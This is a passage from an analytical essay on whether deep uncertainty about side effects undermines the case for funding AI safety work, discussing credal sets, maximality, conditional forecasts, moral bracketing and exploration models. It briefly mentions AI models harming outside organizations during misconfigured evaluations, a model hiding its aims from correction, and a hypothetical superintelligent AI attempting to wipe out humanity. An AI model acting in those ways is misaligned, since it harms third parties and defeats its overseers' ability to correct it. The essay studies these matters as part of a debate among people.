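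She could ask forecasters for the risk if spending on AI safety rises and the risk if it does not. But the difference between the two answers might not be the effect of the spending. Suppose there is a 50% chance of alarming incidents in the next few years. Without extra spending, the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the incidents happen and 2% if they don't. Governments are 80% likely to increase spending after such incidents and 20% likely otherwise, and the extra money cuts the risk by a tenth in either case. An accurate forecaster would then put the risk at about 7.6% if spending rises and 3.6% if it doesn't. The spending would look harmful because it is more likely when the risk is already higher.

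Astral Codex Ten describes the same problem with forecasts about elections and the economy. One solution is to ask for a separate forecast for each combination of relevant circumstances and compare only those in which everything but the policy is the same. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but feasible for AI forecasters. At least one company already does something like this, but no study has measured how well it works.

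### What past AI safety work has done

The results of earlier AI safety work would be better evidence about the sign. DiGiovanni lists several ways that work may have backfired. Early warnings about powerful AI may have encouraged people to found companies to build it and made the technology seem more exciting. They also added stories of AIs turning against people to the text that later models are trained on. He argues that the harm could easily outweigh the benefit if safety is harder to make progress on than capabilities and attracts fewer people.

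Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, is a well-known disputed case. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, published an influential version in 2017, and OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT. It made models better at following instructions and more likely to refuse harmful requests. It also made them much more useful, which helped attract customers, investors and competitors. A critic can argue that safety researchers sped up the race they were worried about, while a defender can argue that companies had every reason to make their models useful and would soon have found this method or another.

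The disagreement is mostly about what would have happened otherwise, which the historical record can't show directly. The method clearly spread and investment in AI clearly grew, but how many months earlier that growth came because of safety researchers is a matter of judgment. Estimates of zero and of a year would both fit the facts.

Recent evidence is also mixed. In a 2026 study, AI systems that carry out research mitigated alignment failures, in which a model behaves in ways its developers don't want. That same year, developers disclosed that models had harmed outside organizations during misconfigured evaluations.

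The study is evidence that safety research can fix problems that people know about and can test for, and that AI systems may be able to do some of the work. It doesn't show that the same methods would correct a model that was hiding its aims. It also doesn't show the effect on the race between developers, since AI systems that can do safety research may be able to do capabilities research too. Accidents during evaluations show that testing can cause harm, but a funder would have to compare that harm with the accidents that testing prevents, which are much harder to count.

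Defenders of AI safety work can also appeal to the sizes of the two fields. Suppose 500 people work on safety and 20,000 on capabilities, and a new result helps each field as much as ten extra researchers would. The result then adds 2% to safety work but only 0.05% to capabilities work. This is a good reason to expect more benefit than harm from work that is equally useful to both fields. The argument is weaker for a method that helps capabilities much more than safety, as critics say learning from human feedback does. The funder also needs to know how much a 2% increase in safety work lowers the risk and how much a 0.05% speedup in capabilities raises it.

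Even the assumption that faster progress is harmful can be disputed. DiGiovanni cites an analysis by Nick Beckstead, who found that speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce the total risk of the most extreme catastrophes, but that the answer depended heavily on quantities that are very hard to estimate. If that is right, the faster progress that critics regard as the main side effect of a safety programme might do good.

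DiGiovanni treats past reversals of this kind as evidence that more are to come. This is reasonable, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often reversals happen, which a list of them doesn't show. If people have changed their minds about eight of the ten safety projects they have examined closely, a funder should be very doubtful about the next one. If it was eight out of 400, a reversal is unlikely, and the average project would still do good unless a reversal does far more harm than a typical success does good. Nobody has published a count of this kind, and it would be hard to make one because people are more likely to re-examine large and controversial projects than small ones that quietly worked or failed.

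The record therefore justifies a credal set that includes both positive and negative effects for AI safety work as a broad category, but not necessarily for every grant. A public campaign about the power of future AI shares several features with the warnings that may have backfired, but a project to fix a security flaw in a company's testing system shares very few, so a funder could reasonably give that project a narrower set.

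### Observations that would change the width

Some of the missing evidence is becoming easier to collect because AI systems can now make many forecasts. According to the Hindustan Times, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a leading forecasting contest, for the first time in September 2026. In a separate comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that a team of ten professional forecasters was still slightly ahead of a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

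These results are for ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. To study causal forecasts, the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilizations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe the whole range of results, which nobody can do with history. A funder would have some reason to narrow her set if forecasters could reliably predict the sign of a decision's effect hundreds of turns later, and a reason to keep it wide if their accuracy fell to chance after a few dozen turns. But the game has fixed rules, so researchers can't use it to test how well anyone copes with entirely new mechanisms.

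DiGiovanni proposes a test closer to this problem. Researchers could compare fields where people have often discovered considerations that changed their whole assessment with fields where such discoveries are rare, and see which forecasting methods stay accurate as the discoveries become more frequent. A method that stayed accurate would deserve more trust on AI, where people on both sides expect further surprises. If every method failed, that would support DiGiovanni's wide ranges for the effects of safety research.

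Developers can also test AI forecasters on past events by giving a system only the information that was available on an earlier date and asking it to predict what happened next. In principle, they could test forecasts over spans of decades and measure how quickly accuracy falls. They would have to make sure the system had learned nothing about later events, which is difficult if it was trained on modern text.

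More of the 2022 tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030. If the most accurate forecasters over those eight years share a view about long-term risk, a funder will have a reason to give that view more weight. That would narrow her range for the level of risk, and so for how much a successful programme could reduce it, but not her range for how likely the programme is to succeed or backfire.

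The most useful evidence on how wide the set should be would come from the programmes themselves. Before making a grant, a funder could write down the side effects she fears and how she would detect them. She might check whether capabilities researchers use the published results, whether companies with a new safeguard release their models sooner, and what the people she hired would otherwise have done. If a series of such checks found side effects much smaller than the intended benefits, she would have less reason to use a set that spans zero for similar programmes. If the checks kept finding large effects that nobody had listed in advance, she should widen her set even for programmes she thought she understood.

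## Whether incomparability stops AI safety work

A funder may study all this evidence and still find that an AI safety grant does good under some members of her credal set and harm under others. Critics often call such a funder paralyzed, but they use the word for three different situations.

### Three meanings of paralysis

People who say incomparability stops AI safety work may mean one of three things. The first is that a funder's decision rule forbids her to act. The worst-case rule, for example, forbids funding a programme whose expected reduction in risk ranges from −0.4 to 0.8 units, because doing nothing guarantees zero. The second is that her rule permits both options, so she may fund the programme or not. The third is that she has no reason to choose one option over the other. This is a stronger claim than the second, since a person may be permitted to do either of two things and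 still have more reason to do one of them.

Maximality never forbids funding merely because it might do harm. If funding and not funding are incomparable, not funding has no more support than funding. Maximality also doesn't always permit every option. In the Sure grant example, it ruled out making no grant.

A funder who stops supporting AI safety because it's unclear whether the work does more good than harm is using an extra rule, such as "act only if acting is better under every probability function in my set." She could just as well use the opposite rule, "stop only if stopping is better under every function." For a programme that has run for ten years, it isn't obvious whether doing nothing means renewing the grant or letting it lapse.

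DiGiovanni concludes that when two options are incomparable, altruists have no impartial reason to favor either, but he never claimed that they should default to inaction. Vinding points out that his conclusion goes beyond the formal rule of maximality, which covers only which options are preferred and which are permitted. Moving from "neither is preferred" to "there is no reason to favor either" requires assuming that the rule captures all impartial reasons. Someone who agrees with DiGiovanni that nobody can weigh the considerations on each side will find that assumption natural.

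### Jane's job offer

In an online exchange with Carl Shulman, another participant describes Jane, who is deciding whether to join the AI safety team at DeepMind, an AI company. Her credence that taking the job would speed up AI development runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and she is confident that speeding it up is bad. Suppose speeding it up has a value of −10 and slowing it down has a value of 10. For each credence *q* in her range, taking the job has an expected value of 10 − 20*q*, which runs from −2 to 2, so she is permitted either to take the job or to refuse it. The participant concludes that a longtermist who chooses in this way is permitted to choose almost any option that is a serious contender.

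Shulman, who also objects to the interval, doubts that Jane has thousands of comparably important considerations to assess. If the list is manageable, she can work through it. He accepts that she has a reason to wait if investigation is likely to change her credence.

If Jane's range doesn't change, she can still decide on other grounds, like the woman with two suitors. Jane may like the work, want to live near her family or have promised a friend on the team that she would come.

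However, maximality applied one step at a time permits her to accept the job, withdraw and then accept it again, which wastes the team's time and leaves her in the same job. As with money pumps, she can avoid this by comparing whole plans and keeping to the one she picks. The same advice matters more for funders, because research groups take years to build, and a funder who switches between incomparable programmes every year may finish none of them.

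New evidence could make the options comparable. If a year in the job moved Jane's range to between 0.6 and 0.7, staying would be worth between −4 and −2 units. Leaving would then be better for every credence in that range, even if she lost one unit by leaving, so maximality would require her to leave.

### Moral norms that do not depend on total consequences

Some people reply to DiGiovanni that they may as well carry on as before, because their best guesses are good reasons if he is wrong, and it doesn't matter what they do if he is right. He answers that on his view the options are incomparable rather than equally good, so they don't drop out of the calculation as a tie would. He adds that what people do still matters, because they have moral reasons that never depended on total consequences, such as integrity, honesty, compassion and care for the people they love.

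Vinding would add reducing obvious suffering nearby. He says someone who passes a stranger in torment should help, even if they can't tell whether helping reduces suffering overall. DiGiovanni finds this appealing but sees a difficulty. Suffering matters to him because of what it is like, wherever and whenever it occurs. If that is the reason for helping, possible suffering elsewhere counts for the same reason, and he can't say that helping reduces suffering overall. A duty to keep a promise doesn't raise this problem, because it concerns what one person owes another.

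Such norms can guide Jane, but they don't all favor AI safety work. A rule against helping to build dangerous things may count against joining an AI company, even on its safety team, while a duty to protect people from a danger one understands unusually well may count in favor. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, a 2026 critique of DiGiovanni, recommends beginning with the reasons for and against particular actions instead of with expected global welfare. This is a sensible way for Jane to deliberate, but if a reason such as "this research would make models safer" counts only because safer models make the world better, she will still have to ask whether the research improves expected global welfare.

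She also needs a way to combine moral views when one of them doesn't rank her options. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord propose ranking options by expected choiceworthiness, the weighted average of how strongly each view supports them. In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025), DiGiovanni shows that this average can fail when one view gives no ranking. His example is kicking a puppy, which might outrage an onlooker into working harder at her AI safety job.

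Suppose someone gives 90% weight to impartial consequentialism, on which refraining from kicking a puppy could be anywhere from 1,000 units worse to 1,000 units better than kicking it, and 10% to the view that one should follow one's conscience, on which refraining is 10 units better. The weighted advantage of refraining then ranges from −899 to 901, so averaging the two views doesn't show even that kicking the puppy is wrong.

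A simple alternative is to choose the option permitted by the views with the most total weight. Both views permit refraining, but only one, with 90% of the weight, permits kicking, so refraining wins by 100% to 90%. But this method ignores how much is at stake. A person who followed it and was 51% confident that shrimp hardly matter morally would eat them for a small pleasure, however great the harm if she is wrong.

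DiGiovanni's own proposal applies bracketing to moral views. For two options, he looks for the largest groups of views that together favor one of them. If every such group favors the same option, he chooses it. In the puppy case, the view that doesn't rank the options is set aside, and the choice follows conscience. The remaining views are still combined according to their weights and stakes, so a small chance of doing great harm can outweigh a minor benefit. Clifton, summarizing the theory he developed with Kollin and colleagues, also suggested that bracketing might help with uncertainty between moral views.

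The method depends on how one counts views, and DiGiovanni admits that it isn't clear when one view should count as two. The result is also less certain for AI safety than for the puppy. Suppose Jane gives 5% weight to the view that people should act on precise best guesses, and her best guess favors the job. Once the view that doesn't rank her options is set aside, the enormous number of future lives at stake on the best-guess view could outweigh everything else, and she would take the job for longtermist reasons. DiGiovanni isn't confident that this would be a mistake. He currently thinks the method favors avoiding arbitrary beliefs and bracketing consequences, which points toward near-term work, because he finds the reasons for that combination stronger. Someone who thinks the case for best guesses is about as strong would not have this reason to set the larger stakes aside.

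### Choosing between similar projects

Two projects that share the same uncertain effects may still be comparable by their total consequences. Suppose Jane can join either of two teams at the same company. Both would speed up or slow down AI development by the same amount, an effect worth 10 − 20*q*. One team also finds dangerous flaws in models before release, which is worth one more unit. That team is better by one unit under every credence in her set, although she can't compare either team with joining neither.

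The better team can keep its advantage if the two teams' side effects differ a little. Suppose it affects the speed of development 20% more than the other team, whether by speeding it up or slowing it down. Its advantage is then 1 + 0.2 × (10 − 20*q*), which ranges from 0.6 to 1.4. If the difference is 50%, the advantage falls to zero when *q* is 0.6. Above 50%, the two teams become incomparable.

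This kind of comparison is most useful for improving a project that someone already intends to carry out. For example, a funder who supports tests of dangerous capabilities can insist that the test systems be properly isolated from the internet, which makes accidents less likely without changing the research. If a change brings a definite benefit and leaves the uncertain effects nearly as they were, maximality requires her to make it.

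DiGiovanni would not accept even these comparisons as they stand, because he denies that remote side effects cancel out. Those who agree with Greaves that such effects cancel out when someone helps an old lady cross the road can say the same about the comparison between the two teams. Even if incomparability leaves open whether to do AI safety work, they may still be able to decide a good deal about how to do it.

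### The Train to Arbitraryland

There should be a point between such easy comparisons and the hardest ones where preferences stop being justified. The short story *The Train to Arbitraryland* (Buhler, 2026) suggests a way to look for it. Passengers on a train try to get off at the last station before the border of a country where people's preferences about the impartial good are no better justified than the opposite ones, but nobody knows where the border is.

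At the first station, someone decides not to press a button that would certainly cause human extinction. The story assumes that extinction is bad (readers who doubt this can substitute another outcome), so the only question is whether an action makes it more or less likely. At the next station, someone can stop a superintelligent AI from trying to wipe out humanity. If no one does, the AI's attempt might fail, and the survivors might learn to prevent later disasters. Buhler compares this to the "Smokey Bear effect", in which putting out every small fire makes a forest more vulnerable to a large one.

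Further stations replace the AI with attackers less likely to succeed, such as a group of bioengineers and then a coalition of nuclear-armed leaders. Later stations are realistic political choices, such as persuading the US government to take extinction risks from nuclear weapons more seriously. "Untargeted AI safety community building" is the last station.

To see how the border can arise, suppose the risk of extinction from all later causes is 10%, and surviving an attack would lower it by somewhere between zero and five percentage points.

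| Chance that the attack succeeds | Total risk if someone stops it | Total risk if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90.5% to 91% |
| 10% | 10% | 14.5% to 19% |
| 1% | 10% | 6% to 10.9% |

Stopping the attack is clearly better in the first two rows. In the third, letting it go ahead might lower the total risk, so the options are incomparable. Stopping the attack is clearly better only when its chance of success is above about 5.3%. If surviving the attack could lower later risk by only one percentage point, that threshold would fall to about 1.1%. The threshold therefore depends on the size of the side effects one takes seriously, and evidence that they are small lowers it toward more realistic cases.

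Buhler uses the story to separate two claims. "Unconditional cluelessness" is the claim that nobody could justify an impartial preference in any situation, even an invented one. The extinction button is a counterexample. "Expansive cluelessness" is the same claim limited to people living today and nearly all the choices they actually face. This second claim is the natural reading of DiGiovanni's argument, and the story doesn't refute it. One of the two main characters always gets off before the first realistic station, though she can't say exactly where she should.

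One commenter objected that the button case proves little, because the story defines the button by its long-run result. If the button were only labelled as causing extinction, and the label could be wrong, the comparison would no longer be automatic. Buhler replied with the case of the superintelligent AI, which is likely but not certain to succeed. The commenter thought this case works only to the extent that people already have some idea of the long-run expected value, which they lack in real decisions. This objection fairly limits what the easy cases prove, but they do show that a preference can survive some risk of backfire. Anyone who thinks that no real AI safety project supports such a preference then has to say which added complication rules it out.

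### Saving, research and building capacity

An altruist who can't tell which projects help might try to leave her successors better placed to find out. Vinding's first choices are research to improve estimates and a reserve of money and skilled people. The research helps show where to use the reserve, which can also fund more research. He also thinks that new considerations have reversed the case for specific large interventions more often than the case for learning and saving.

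DiGiovanni distinguishes capacity building that changes a lot in the world from capacity building that tries not to. He puts movement building and gaining influence over AI development in the first group. Helping the United States win a race to advanced AI, for example, might strengthen liberal democratic values but increase the chance that the AI is misaligned. Saving money and doing selectively shared research belong to the second group, but he thinks they have the same problem. Other donors might imitate someone who saves and so miss a chance that won't come again. Research might draw someone's attention to a strategy that turns out worse than what they would have done anyway.

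Even if the research would succeed, she may have no preference now between doing it and not doing it. Suppose that without it she would later take an action worth −5 units on one credence function in her present set and 4 on the other. With it, she would take an action worth 1 and 2 on those same functions. The research leads to a better action on the first function but a worse one on the second, so under maximality she has no preference. Vinding's midpoint rule favors the research to degree 0.4.

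Vinding also cites studies that followed people over years and found that core values such as benevolence are fairly stable in adulthood, so savers need not expect their future selves to abandon altruism. DiGiovanni replies that this doesn't address his main worry, which is side effects on lasting outcomes such as which values come to control the future. Keeping a low profile reduces those side effects, but it may also reduce the intended benefit, so it helps only if the side effects shrink more than the benefit does.

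Timing matters too. A commenter on Vinding's essay observed that better technology may make a project far cheaper later, but the chance to carry it out may disappear in the meantime. Both apply to AI safety. Better AI systems may eventually do in a week what now takes a research team a year, but money saved for 2040 would be of little use if a catastrophe happened in 2030.

### Learning by acting

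Patterns of action may also be easier to assess than single acts. The philosopher James Lenman argued that consequentialism can't guide anyone, because people don't know most of the consequences of their actions. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, replied on statistical grounds that some patterns of action will tend to have better consequences even if nobody can foresee the results of each act.

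Judging many acts together helps more when their unknown effects are independent. Suppose each of 10,000 acts does one unit of visible good and also has a side effect of plus or minus 10 units. If the side effects are independent and equally likely to be good or bad, they typically add up to about 1,000 units either way, far less than the 10,000 units of visible good. If they all have the same unknown sign, they add up to 100,000 units either way. The side effects of AI safety grants may well share a sign, since each grant that leads to more published research could speed up the same AI race.

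Another argument for repeated action is that people learn from it. *The Learning Trap* (2026), a competition entry, tests this with simulations. According to its authorship note, the AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote all of the essay and code. Dan, the software engineer who submitted it, chose the argument from several that the model proposed, directed the work and reproduced the results, but did not edit the text.

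In the first simulation, an agent chooses at each of 500 steps between ten interventions and a safe option worth zero. The interventions' true values per step come from a bell curve centered on zero, so about half are harmful. The agent observes a noisy result each time it acts. Over 300 runs, an agent with precise credences gained about 661 units on average. An agent that used a credal set and picked at random among the options maximality permits gained about 670, but the difference is not statistically significant. Another agent with the same credal set acted only when an intervention beat the safe option under every member of the set. It never acted, so it learned nothing and gained zero.

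The loss therefore came from favoring inaction, which maximality doesn't require. But the simulated agents can see how well an intervention works soon after trying it, whereas nobody sees the total effects of an AI safety grant. The second simulation removes this feedback, and acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin over 200,000 one-time choices with evenly balanced evidence. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such cases.

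The third model compares policies. A familiar activity yields one unit per step. An unfamiliar one yields two units per step if it turns out well, but a single attempt causes a harm of 50 units if it turns out badly, after which the agent goes back to the familiar one. One attempt reveals which is the case. Let *p* be the chance that it turns out well and *T* the number of steps available. Trying it gains *T* units if it goes well and loses 51 if it goes badly (the harm and one step's normal yield), so trying is better when

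*p* > 51/(*T* + 51)

Trying is better only if *p* is above 84% when the agent has ten steps, but a little over 9% is enough when it has 500. An agent whose credence ranges from 15% to 90% should prefer to try if it has 500 steps, because trying is better for every probability in its set. This result doesn't require a best guess, and readers can check it without trusting the code.

DiGiovanni grants for the sake of argument that exploring is better for some value of *T*, but objects that nobody knows how much time there is. If *T* could be anything from 50 to 500, then at *p* = 0.15 the expected result of trying ranges from a loss of about 36 units to a gain of about 32, so exploring is no longer preferable. He adds that finding new considerations is much easier than finding all those that determine whether an action is good or bad overall. In the model, one attempt reveals everything, but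 real altruists might need a very long time. Assuming an unlimited future wouldn't solve this, because the possible harms would then be unlimited too. Dan replied that he and DiGiovanni disagree about the facts of how clueless people are and how quickly experience can change that.

For AI safety, the time available may be short, and a bad first attempt could have lasting effects instead of a one-time loss. But in the model, experiments are easier to justify when the possible harm is smaller. If it were 5 units instead of 50, an agent with the same credences would prefer to try with as few as 35 steps. That favors small projects that people can stop and that produce results early, provided the funder can defend a limit on the harm they might do.
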